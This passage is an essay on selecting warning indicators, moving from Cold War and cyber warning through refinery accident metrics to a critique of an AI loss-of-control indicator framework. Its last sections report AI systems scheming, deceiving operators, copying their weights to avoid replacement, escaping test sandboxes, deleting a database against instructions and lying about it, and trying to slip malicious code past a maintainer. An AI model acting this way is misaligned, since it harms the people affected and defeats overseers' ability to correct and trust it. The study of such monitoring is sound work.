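Analysts in training now learn to test whether each indicator is observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. *Indicators* (2012), a set of slides from the analytic training firm Pherson Associates, lists these five criteria. An indicator is observable if somebody can collect the evidence, and valid if it reflects what the staff thinks it reflects. It is reliable if different observers would report the same thing, and stable if it keeps its meaning long enough for comparisons over time. Few indicators are unique to one hypothesis, so in practice the last test is whether the indicator is distinctive, meaning much more likely under one hypothesis than under the others.

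Patton's subway closures make a good candidate. The indicator could be that at least three central stations stay shut for a full working day, with no notice of repairs, while fire engines are missing from their usual stations. Embassy staff could observe this and would mostly agree on whether it had happened, whereas two diplomats could disagree about what counts as "abnormal activity in the subway". The indicator's validity depends on a guess that Soviet authorities would clear subway stations to use as shelters and move fire engines away from likely targets. It would become unstable if Moscow began rebuilding its subway, because closures would become common and earlier records would no longer show what was normal.

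The closures can be distinctive when compared with one hypothesis but not with another. The figures below are invented, and each column represents one hypothesis about what is happening in a given month.

| | Attack planned | Attack feared | Ordinary month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before any sign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 98% |
| Chance of seeing the closures | 40% | 40% | 1% |
| Probability after the closures | 2.2% | 43% | 55% |
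| Chance that the authorities then announce a drill | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after the announcement | 0.2% | 44% | 56% |

The closures are 40 times as probable when the Soviets are planning an attack as in an ordinary month, so observing them raises the probability of a planned attack from 0.1% to 2.2%. But they are equally probable when Soviet leaders only fear an attack, so fear remains 19 times as probable as a plan to attack. The closures are therefore evidence that something is wrong, but not of whether the Soviets are preparing an attack or taking precautions against one.

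The public announcement of a drill is evidence against a planned attack. If Patton was right that an attacker would seek surprise, leaders planning an attack would have good reason to keep quiet, so the announcement lowers the probability of an attack to about 0.2%. However, a careful opponent could stage the drill as cover.

In Pherson Associates' version of this exercise, analysts list the scenarios across the top of a grid and rate how likely each indicator is to appear under each one, using words from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely" instead of numbers. They drop indicators with few "unlikely" ratings, because such indicators fit almost any scenario. They also ask whether an indicator's presence would rule a scenario out.

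They also check the whole list for redundancy and gaps. Closed stations and missing fire engines could both result from one civil defence order, so listing them separately might count a single decision twice. A list of only such items would also miss an attack by leaders who skipped civil defence preparations to preserve surprise. Adding the unit that transports nuclear weapons would fill part of that gap.

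Some indicators are distinctive only in combination with others. The firm's signs that one gang has come to dominate an area include a fall in violence between gangs. Good policing could also cause that fall, but it would not explain why merchants report paying protection money to a single gang.

### Adapting the method to cyber attacks

An attacker on a computer network can prepare largely in private, without an army. *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents* (Lilly, Ablon and colleagues, 2019), written for a conference of NATO's cyber defence centre, responds to a complaint among NATO agencies and member governments that they mostly react to such attacks after they happen. It examines the methods that American intelligence developed for other threats and proposes a general approach that governments and companies could use. It then applies this approach to a campaign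 that began on November 14, 2018, in which the Russian hacking group APT29 sent deceptive emails to American government agencies, think tanks and businesses. Microsoft reported that the emails imitated OneDrive file-sharing notices and that the targets appeared to be mainly organisations that make or influence policy.

Patton's first question also applies fairly well to such a campaign. The planner has to choose the recipients, find their addresses, set up servers and write a message that people will open. An outsider, such as a company that registers web addresses, could observe some of these steps. Patton's question about commitment is much harder to answer, because the steps are cheap and ordinary criminals take them too.

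A terrorist's cyber attack may use the same tactics as a criminal's, but a government would probably want to respond to it differently. *Using Intent Based Indications and Warning to Prevent Terrorist Cyber Attacks* (2023), by MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the American government, therefore calls for indicators that distinguish attackers by intent. In the 2018 campaign, the best such indicator was probably the choice of recipients, since a thief would have found more to steal at a bank than at a think tank.

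The 2018 case is a limited test of the approach because a test on a known attack cannot show how many false alarms the method would have raised when no campaign was coming.

### Attacks unlike the last one

The main objection to indicator lists is that staff can fit a list so closely to the last attack that it misses a new kind. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA, 2018) found that many organisations concentrate too narrowly on known cyber threats and techniques. Pherson Associates warn that an outdated list can be harmful, because it may encourage analysts to discard new evidence and may falsely reassure the people who read their reports.

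Kimmelman (2017), in *Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence*, argues that Cold War indicators are no longer sufficient because states and their armies are no longer the only threat. She proposes watching people instead, looking for motives, conditions, opportunities, triggers and the direction in which someone is moving. The indicators she suggests include social media activity and the stability of food prices. These could apply to attackers without armies, but most would score poorly on distinctiveness. Food prices rise in many places where nobody is planning an attack, so the likelihood ratio for that indicator must be close to 1.

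A list of indicators need not be limited to what happened before the last attack. The Army's lesson forbids analysts to predict from past activity alone, and analysts who start from what an opponent must do to attack can include steps that no opponent has yet taken. Grabo accepts that no list covers everything. She recommends also keeping a chronology, in which analysts enter every report that might be connected with hostile action under the date the event happened. They need not show how the entries are related, or even understand them. She calls the chronology a catch-all for anomalies and argues that "all crises are made up of anomalies", though not all anomalies lead to crises.

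The chronology resolves part of the objection, but it takes so much work that few people keep one. And because nobody named the anomalies in advance, nobody has considered how often they occur in quiet times, so analysts have to judge how significant they are during a crisis.

A chronology also cannot include what nobody has seen, or prevent analysts from drawing the wrong conclusion from what they have. Early on August 13, 1961, the East Germans closed the border between East and West Berlin. Western intelligence collected more information there than almost anywhere else in the communist world, and Grabo, who was quick to complain when others overlooked indications, found hardly any that they had missed. Analysts had examined the evidence carefully, but it suggested that the communists would stop refugees by cutting off access to Berlin from the rest of East Germany, which would have been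 less drastic and less effective. The following year the Soviet Union sent thousands of combat troops to Cuba, along with missiles and tanks, and no rumour of their movement inside the Soviet Union reached the West. The Americans realised that something unusual was happening only because the force had to travel by ship.

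## Choosing indicators of an accident

Because nobody plans an accident, engineers can look for signs that whatever keeps a plant safe is weakening, rather than for steps an opponent would have to take first. One method measures whether each of the plant's barriers, the safeguards such as alarms and relief valves that stop a fault from becoming a disaster, is in place and working. Another, which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, checks whether the plant still meets the assumptions designers made when they judged it safe. An explosion at a Texas oil refinery in 2005 is a good test of both methods, because managers there were closely watching a safety indicator that had just improved.

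### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, a distillation tower flooded at BP's refinery in Texas City while workers were restarting a unit that processes hydrocarbons. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency, investigated the accident for two years. Its *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* describes a geyser-like release from a vent stack and a series of explosions at about 1:20 p.m., which killed 15 workers and injured 180. According to preliminary findings in CSB (2005), all the dead were in or around work trailers, some of them as close as 121 feet to the release.

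The operators did not know how full the tower was. In *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry*, Leveson (2013) writes that they believed the liquid was below its proper limit, and that the vessel had no sensors above its maximum fill level. Her later paper, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), adds that some of the unit's alarms and level sensors were out of order because BP had put off maintenance. The drum that should have caught the overflow was too small.

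The refinery was doing well by the measure BP watched most closely, its injury rate. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, reports that this rate was a third of the industry average. It improved so much in 2004 that BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce. The official injury rate leaves out deaths, so it did not include the three people who died at the refinery that same year, two of them in accidents involving the process.

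BP also counted spills and other escapes of material, which rose by 208, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, because two such counts would typically differ by about 32 if spills occurred independently at an unchanged rate. Better reporting might account for some of it, but BP's managers had little incentive to find out. Half of most workers' bonus depended on cutting costs and 10% on safety, which BP measured by injuries. Senior managers' individual contracts contained no measure of process safety.

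There were many other signs. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists attempts from 1991 onwards to get rid of drums like the one that overflowed, and earlier cases of overfilled towers. A 2002 study warned of an impending major incident at the site. A 2003 audit found that "the condition of infrastructure and assets is poor". One of the key risks recorded for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone", and BP cut the budget again that year. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) quotes the CSB's finding that 23 people had died at the refinery in the 30 years before the explosion.

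These signs did not appear in an order that could have been put on a phased list. The drum was a long-standing design weakness, while the instruments had deteriorated more recently. The low injury rate also misled the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, not just BP. OSHA concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, as EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports, so inspectors had little reason to visit a refinery with a low rate.

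At the CSB's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent panel under James Baker, a former U.S. secretary of state. The panel reported in January 2007 and found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's American refineries, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. Its job did not include finding the root causes of the explosion. It concluded that BP had wrongly treated injury rates as a measure of process safety. It also concluded that relying too heavily on lagging indicators had left BP less able to notice worsening conditions.

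### Personal safety and process safety

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, thinks the panel treated two different complaints as one. Personal safety covers hazards such as falls, crushed hands and vehicle accidents. Process safety is about preventing the escape of toxic or flammable material from the plant's equipment, which can kill many people at once. Most injuries and deaths at work come from personal hazards, so an injury rate mainly reflects how well a company manages those, and no airline would use its staff's injury rate as evidence that it flies safely.

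Whether an indicator is leading or lagging is a separate matter, and all four combinations exist.

| | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
| Personal safety | Overdue ladder inspections | Injury rate |
| Process safety | Overdue alarm tests | Fires and spills |

Hopkins argues that the injury rate was useless at Texas City because it measured the wrong hazard, and that a leading indicator of the same hazard would have been no more useful. Managers who switched from counting injuries to counting ladder inspections would have learned nothing about the tower. The rising count of spills was the better warning, although the panel classed it as lagging. The panel seems to have partly recognized this, since the measure it most wanted BP to adopt was also a lagging indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, releases and process-related injuries.

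Hopkins's test is whether the event happens often enough to give a meaningful rate. A regulator can track deaths across a whole industry from year to year, but a single site may go many years without a death, so its managers have to count something more frequent. Even a large company has too few catastrophic explosions to calculate a meaningful rate. BP's internal report on the explosion took a similar view, preferring leading indicators but accepting lagging ones if the incidents were relevant and frequent.

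This argument is convincing about Texas City. The labels "leading" and "lagging" still have some use, because a warning has to arrive in time for someone to act, and spills increase after the neglect that causes them. Counting overdue repairs might have revealed the trouble a year or two earlier. But being leading isn't enough reason to choose an indicator, and a manager should first ask which hazard each one concerns.

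Some warnings cannot usefully be counted. Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia also had an excellent injury record, but part of the plant became unusually cold before the 1998 explosion there. Hopkins argues that Esso should have treated this as a warning, although the event was too unusual to serve as a performance measure. It is the kind of anomaly that Grabo wanted analysts to record in a chronology.

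### Measuring the safeguards

To derive indicators from barriers, engineers ask how they would know that each safeguard had stopped working. For an alarm that should sound when a tower is too full, they can count how many tests staff carry out on time, how many of those tests the alarm fails, and how often the liquid passes the limit in normal operation without setting it off. Britain's Health and Safety Executive used all three kinds of measure in a 2006 guide.

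The three indicators can disagree. Staff may test every alarm on schedule and find that many do not work, or fall behind on the tests while every alarm works. Hopkins notes that the Baker panel's examples of this sort of monitoring all concern whether the work was done, not what it found. He would give most weight to failures in use, because each one means that a real upset has already got past a defence. He would turn to test results or test schedules only when failures in use are too rare to count. He is also wary of tying pay to measures of activity, since managers can raise the number of people trained by shortening the course.

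The best-known standard of this kind, the American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754*, came out of the Texas City inquiries. Its current edition, the third (2021), sorts indicators into four tiers. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, publishes a free guide with matching definitions, *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022).

| Tier | What companies count | Use |
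|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious results, such as a death, an official evacuation of the community, or fire damage of $100,000 or more | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser results, such as a recordable injury or fire damage between $2,500 and $100,000 | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, including near misses | Inside the facility |
| 4 | How well people follow operating discipline and management systems | Inside the facility |

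A release can also qualify for Tier 1 or 2 by its size alone, if enough material escapes within an hour. The threshold depends on how dangerous the material is. To compare sites, a company divides its number of Tier 1 events by the hours its staff worked and multiplies by 200,000, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A refinery with three such events in 4 million hours would have a rate of 0.15. Each Tier 1 event also receives severity points on a scale of 1, 3, 9, 27 in each of five categories, such as harm to people and cost of damage. The highest possible score is 135.

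These definitions deal with Hopkins's main complaint. They count a worker's fall from a ladder in a process unit only if a chemical release caused it. They are less satisfactory on stability, one of the criteria for indicators of attack. The 2021 revision moved outdoor spills of strong acids from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and dropped spills of moderate acids altogether. CCPS points out that the number of reported events may fall even if no less acid escapes. Anyone comparing figures from before and after 2021 has to allow for this.

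If the standard had existed in 2004, the refinery's two process-related deaths, which the injury rate left out, would have been Tier 1 events. Earlier overfillings would have counted as near misses in Tier 3, and neglected maintenance would have appeared somewhere in Tier 4. That would have been a large improvement, but measures of existing safeguards give little information about safeguards that nobody installed. Tests of the plant's equipment would not have revealed that a high-level sensor was missing, and none of the plant's alarms were related to where BP had parked the trailers.

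There is a further difficulty when several safeguards depend on the same thing. Suppose an overfilled tower leads to disaster only if three safeguards are all out of action, and each is out of action 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are out together 0.1% of the time. Now suppose they share a maintenance budget. One year in ten the budget is too small and each safeguard is out 55% of the time, while in other years each is out 5% of the time. Each still averages 10%, so the three separate indicators look the same over the long run. But if the safeguards fail independently within each kind of year, all three are out together

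0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.017,

or about 1.7% of the time, which is 17 times as often. An inspector who finds one safeguard out of action should then put the chance that all three are out at about 17%, instead of 1%.

Something like this happened on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010. The blowout preventer, the device that should have sealed the well, had backup parts that shared a weakness. The parts were assumed to be independent, and an indicator for each one would not have tested that assumption.

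### Checking the assumptions

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, proposes directly monitoring the assumptions on which safety depends. She adapted the idea from a planning method that the RAND Corporation devised for the U.S. Army. She defines a leading indicator as a sign that one of these assumptions has failed or become dangerously weak. The assumption may have been false from the beginning, or changes to the plant may have weakened or invalidated it.

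Engineers using Leveson's method first identify the losses people want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then ask how each control meant to prevent those states could go wrong. It might fail to act, take a harmful action, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. Engineers ask the same questions about software, operators and senior managers, so the analysis can cover budget decisions as well as valves. From each answer, they identify something the designers took for granted. The method is similar to Patton's, except that he asked what an enemy must do before attacking, while Leveson asks what must remain true for the plant to stay safe.

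One of her examples is NASA. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, the agency gave an independent technical authority the power to set safety standards and approve exceptions to them.

- **Assumption:** engineers bring safety decisions to the authority and wait for its approval.
- **How it could fail:** reviews take so long that engineers start to work around them.
- **Indicator:** the time taken to complete a review is rising.
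- **Check:** a named person collects the review times at set intervals.
- **Planned response:** if the times rise significantly, managers find out why and change the organisation to bring them down.

The indicator is early because it can appear before any engineer has evaded a review, and the data are easy to collect. Leveson does not say how large a rise is significant. The managers would need a threshold, such as a median review time above 20 working days for two consecutive months, or they could argue about the trend indefinitely. She insists that they decide in advance how to respond, because people who must decide what a bad sign means after it appears often find reasons to discount it. A slow review is weak evidence by itself, since the authority might be taking more care.

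Several assumptions can fail long before an accident without anyone checking them. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots on a collision course which of them should climb and which should descend. Its designers assumed that pilots would follow the system even if an air traffic controller contradicted it, that airlines would train them to do so, and that two controllers would be on duty. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. The control centre had been leaving one controller alone at night for some time, and one of the airlines had long failed to give its pilots the training. Either fact could have served as an indicator, regardless of which was discovered first.

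At Texas City, the corresponding assumption was that operators could tell how full the tower was. Anyone checking it would have looked for an instrument that measured the level above the normal range and found none. The method's advantage over measuring safeguards is clearest here, though the crucial assumption is always easier to name after an accident.

When deciding what to monitor, engineers usually estimate how likely each hazard is and set the unlikely ones aside. Leveson distrusts these estimates and cites the lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787 as one reason. Boeing assumed one battery failure of the relevant kind in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. She would instead consider monitoring any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's life, and would set priorities by the severity of the possible harm.

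The rule helps prevent overconfidence, but it gives managers little help in interpreting a sign. Überlingen's control centre, for example, had operated on many nights with one controller and no collision. To know how worried to be, managers still need at least a rough likelihood ratio for the failed assumption. The length of the list is less of a problem than it seems. An analysis of NASA's new authority produced 250 risks, but most did not need continual monitoring. Just before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme was collecting 600 measures a month, and Leveson says that none of them helped to predict it.

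### Evidence that the indicators predict accidents

To estimate an indicator's likelihood ratio, researchers would have to record it at many plants, both with and without major accidents. At the base rate in the earlier example, they would need about 10,000 plant-years of records to observe ten failures.

Published research falls far short of this. In *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) draw on their 2016 literature review and compare the indicators in use with the main theories of how accidents happen. They find many publications about process safety indicators but few empirical studies. If leading and lagging indicators were connected, a change in one should be followed by a change in the other, but nobody had demonstrated this. They also find no conclusive evidence linking a company's safety culture to its level of safety. They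 conclude that most published indicators are not "solid" enough. This conclusion is about the state of the research, so some indicators may work even though nobody has shown it.

The clearest numerical result comes from Thorsen's analysis of some of the world's largest oil and gas companies from 2008 to 2011, described in *Monitoring major accident risk in offshore oil and gas activities by leading indicators* (Thorsen and Njå, 2014). She found no correlation between the companies' injury rates and their rates of fatal accidents. This agrees with Hopkins, but the test is rough because four years is a short time to measure a death rate, and many deaths in the industry come from falls and vehicles rather than explosions.

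Thorsen and Njå then looked for better indicators by studying accident reports and earlier research and interviewing seven offshore installation managers and five technical integrity staff at one large company. The managers disagreed sharply about their existing indicators. About half valued the counts of serious incidents and gas or oil leaks, while some thought no indicator was suitable for monitoring major accidents. The integrity staff were mostly more positive, especially about the indicators that track overdue maintenance and failed tests on safety-critical equipment. The study ends with a list of 16 indicators, including those two, the number of permits for work that could ignite gas, and staff turnover over six months. None fully met Thorsen and Njå's own criteria, and they did not test whether any indicator had changed before an accident.

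The criteria for choosing indicators may be part of the problem. CCPS lists eleven qualities of a good indicator, including that it should be repeatable, timely, easy to use and open to audit. None of them requires an indicator to be distinctive, as the criteria for indicators of attack do. CCPS also argues that Tier 2 events are a leading indicator for Tier 1 events, because both reveal weak layers of protection. This is reasonable, but it relies on a theory of how accidents happen. A company with good data on both tiers could check whether Tier 2 events do predict Tier 1 events.

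More recent work has not filled the gap. *Unravelling the Gordian knot of leading indicators* (Bayramova, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) sorted 3,451 publications by subject and analysed 468 on health and safety in detail. Researchers still defined leading indicators inconsistently, with some classing a near miss as leading and others as lagging. Many agreed that indicators have to suit the particular company and do not generalise. If so, it is much harder to pool data from many plants, which is the obvious way to collect enough accidents. The review describes the literature on leading indicators but does not measure how well any of them predict.

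### Leaks, and the case for Leveson's method

In her 2026 paper, Leveson writes that leaks, a common leading indicator in the process industries, would not have revealed the rising risk before the major process accidents of the past few decades. She gives no count of leaks before those accidents to support this.

Her strongest example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst, the material that speeds up the intended reaction. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The two reacted, gas built up, and the reactor exploded. An indicator as simple as "the supplier has changed the catalyst" would have pointed directly to the danger, whereas a count of leaks would have been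 irrelevant. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell plants, without an explosion.

Texas City is a poor case for Leveson's claim. Escapes of material there rose by 52% in the two years before the explosion, and Hopkins treats the increase as a critical indicator that BP disregarded. It was an available warning that the plant was deteriorating, although a defender of Leveson could fairly reply that it gave no hint of an overfilled tower and that other refineries may have had similar increases without exploding. Her claim is probably right about accidents that follow an unnoticed change in design or materials, but too sweeping about accidents that follow years of neglect.

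It is also uncertain whether Leveson's own indicators do better. In the most direct trial, Dokas and colleagues applied an extension of her method at a drinking-water treatment plant. She reports that they identified 43 warning signs, six of which the staff already used, and that managers and staff thought only 14 of the 43 important enough to add to the plant's safety system. So the method can produce signs that experienced people had overlooked and consider useful, but the trial did not establish whether the signs appear before accidents or how often they appear when nothing is wrong.

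A comparison at a fertiliser plant, which Leveson considers the most scientific so far, produced more striking results. Before a system for removing carbon dioxide went into operation, one team examined it using HAZOP, the process industry's standard method, in which analysts look for ways conditions could deviate from the design. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team then applied Leveson's hazard analysis without knowing about the fire. With less than half the people and less than half the time, it identified the fire's causes and the necessary corrections.

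That is impressive, but the comparison was uneven because the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP was already known to have missed something. HAZOP could not have done better on that point. A fair trial would include plants chosen without regard to which method had failed there. With one plant and one fire, it is also impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the people involved. The trial compared two ways of finding hazards in a design, but it did not test whether indicators drawn from either analysis would have changed before the fire, or how often the same indicators would have changed at plants that never had a fire.

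## Indicator lists and incident counts for AI systems

An AI system can fail through neglect or poor design, as a refinery can, but it may also pursue an aim that nobody gave it and hide what it is doing. A list of warning signs for AI therefore has to cover both accidents and behavior closer to a hostile act. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published such a list in February 2026. Other researchers count incidents in which AI systems disobey or mislead people. The list needs these counts because, once every sign on it has appeared somewhere, it is more useful to know whether any of them is becoming more common.

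### Seven indicators of loss of control

IST drew its indicators mainly from four closed meetings, held between April and October 2025, with participants from leading AI companies, safety research groups, universities and policy organisations. It also interviewed researchers and engineers and ran two exercises that simulated an AI crisis. The list rests on expert judgment and published experiments. Patton could work out what an army has to do before it attacks, but nobody knows what would have to happen before an AI system escaped human control beyond recovery, because nobody has yet seen it happen.

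| Indicator | Meaning | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to comply | Missing or invented accounts of the system's reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | Behaviour that varies with how susceptible the user is |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | Answers that differ between tests and real use |
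| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | A return to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or help beyond set limits | Unexpected network connections or permission requests |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | Poor results in new settings after success in training |
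| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour after release | A slow decline in truthfulness, or unlogged changes to the model |

The first five are mostly things an opponent might do. The last two are closer to Leveson's failed assumptions, since designers assume that a model has learned the intended goal and that it still behaves as it did in testing. In one experiment that IST cites, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the program ignored it and carried on to the end, because it had learned to go right.

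IST expects loss of control to emerge gradually, but it puts the seven indicators in no sequence and observes that they often appear together. Some are much easier to observe than others. Unauthorised resource acquisition is the easiest to detect because a request for new permissions leaves a record. Scheming is harder to establish because an observer has to show both that the system was pursuing a goal nobody intended and that it was hiding this.

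### When every sign has already appeared

According to IST, all seven indicators have appeared in experiments, academic research and products in use. It describes eleven cases and labels each with at least one indicator. Scheming and self-preservation appear four times each, deception three times, goal misgeneralization twice, and manipulation and drift once each. IST labels none of the cases as unauthorised resource acquisition, although one seems to fit. In that experiment, when developers seemed about to replace them, models sometimes copied their own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, to another server. IST's claim is therefore less well documented for this indicator than for the others.

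If the claim is right, the presence of an indicator no longer distinguishes danger from normal operation. An analyst who checks every year whether anyone has documented each of the seven indicators will find that someone has, whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Each indicator therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and finding all seven does not change the probability of catastrophe.

The framework's definitions made this likely. IST counts laboratory experiments as indications, and researchers who set out to provoke a behaviour will often succeed, so the first indication may reflect their persistence more than any growing danger. Some of the indicators are also very broad. IST illustrates goal misgeneralization with a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 computer files written by AI. Human programmers write insecure code too, so an indicator that covers ordinary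 bad code will be present almost everywhere and would score poorly on distinctiveness.

A narrower wording would help because it could be true one year and false the next. An example is "For two months running, agents used unauthorized access in more than one task in 10,000." Checking this would require knowing how many tasks the agents had carried out.

### The six warning levels

IST partly addresses the problem through its warning levels, which reflect where the signs appear, how often, and in what combination. "Production" here means real use rather than research or testing.

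| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Several research findings that point to the same indicator, or isolated production incidents; sporadic behaviour in deployment |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across several production incidents; two or more indicators in the same system or context; signs that grow more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
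| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; autonomous operation that undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Compromised controls, ineffective corrections and harm at scale; autonomous pursuit of misaligned goals with effects that cascade across connected systems |

Levels 0 and 1 were already out of date when published, since by IST's own account indications had already occurred in production. IST declined to say which of the remaining levels applied. It also acknowledged that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale and may act too quickly for people to contain them. The higher levels may therefore come too late to be of much use as warnings.

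One of the eleven cases shows how hard the levels are to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told the operator that nobody could restore the data. IST labels this deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case combines these three indicators with concealment and measurable harm, all of which are listed under Level 4. But IST also describes the event as isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like Level 2.

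The three labels are weaker evidence than they seem because they all describe one act. By covering up an error, the assistant created a false belief, avoided correction and hid a departure from its instructions, and each of these counts as a separate indicator. Patton's closed subway stations and missing fire engines carried the same risk of double counting. Because the definitions overlap heavily, a rule that counts indicators will tend to exaggerate cases of concealment.

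### The incidents of summer 2026

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) on August 6, 2026, applied the framework to the summer's incidents. In the first, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and reached a production database at Hugging Face, which later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions over four and a half days. IST classed this as unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation. In the second, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found six in which its models had reached the open internet and gained access to real systems at three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. IST classed this only as unauthorised resource acquisition.

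The third incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that staff ran 122 times with seven models. Staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, as they usually do in such tests. On July 28 the security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the cause. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive its human maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. IST found three indicators in this incident: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation.

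IST's figures for the case are wrong. It attributes 15 of 17 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI recorded 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol. IST most likely mistook the 17 for the total and subtracted the two. The error doesn't affect the warning level, but errors like it spread when people copy counts from summaries.

AISI cautions that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent. They occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs.

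| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These rates are not a reliable guide to the models' normal tendencies, because staff had misconfigured the task in a number of runs, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not succeed within the rules. The runs were also not independent, since one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm. AISI does not yet know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, but it regards the case as the first in which it has seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

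### Level 2 or Level 4?

IST rated the three incidents Level 2 because the behaviour had moved from testing into production and the incidents converged on one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. In February either condition would have been enough for Level 2, but the August explanation joins them with "and". The difference does not affect this rating, since IST considers both conditions met, but it would matter for a single isolated incident. In August IST also listed scheming among the behaviours that converged, but did not attribute it to any of the three incidents.

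The UK case is the hardest to reconcile with Level 2, because the convergence of three indicators in a single case appears under Level 4. Level 4's first four conditions are separated by semicolons, and the table doesn't indicate whether a case must meet all of them or only one. If all are necessary, the UK case falls short of Level 4, because it was not widespread and caused no known harm. It still seems to qualify for Level 3, where the co-occurrence of two indicators in the same system is a separate condition followed by "and/or", and so appears to be sufficient. On that reading, the Hugging Face intrusion, with its two indicators, also belongs at Level 3 or above.

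"Production" is just as uncertain. The UK agents were running in a controlled evaluation, but their actions reached real people.

| Reading of the framework | Level of the UK case |
|---|---|
| The place where the agent was running decides | 1 |
| The place where its actions took effect decides, and the case was isolated | 2 |
| Two indicators in one system are enough for Level 3 | 3 |
| Any one of the Level 4 conditions is enough | 4 |

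The framework also doesn't make clear whether its levels apply to the state of the world or to single events. "Widespread production incidents" describes the state of the world, while "three or more indicators in a single case" describes one event. An event may be alarming while the general situation is calm, or the reverse.

Level 2 may well be sensible, given that a careful maintainer stopped the attempt and nobody found any harm. But in that case the level came from someone's judgment rather than from the published conditions. This matters because IST intends the levels to trigger agreed responses, and two organisations could both follow the text and respond quite differently. It would help to separate the questions that the scale combines, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) does by placing each scenario on two axes: severity, meaning how many people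 it affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The UK case would score low on both, and assessors could then record the number of indicators as evidence about what the agent was doing instead of as a measure of damage.

### Counting incidents from public posts

Test incidents cannot show how AI systems behave in ordinary use. To find out, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched for conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X (*Scheming in the wild*, 2026). All three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. AISI paid for the prototype of what became the Loss of Control Observatory.

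The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. Each post mentioned AI and either suspicious behaviour or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. These are the "transcripts" counted in the study's summary, but the first screen was deliberately permissive and most of these posts contained nothing credible. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each one from 0 to 9.

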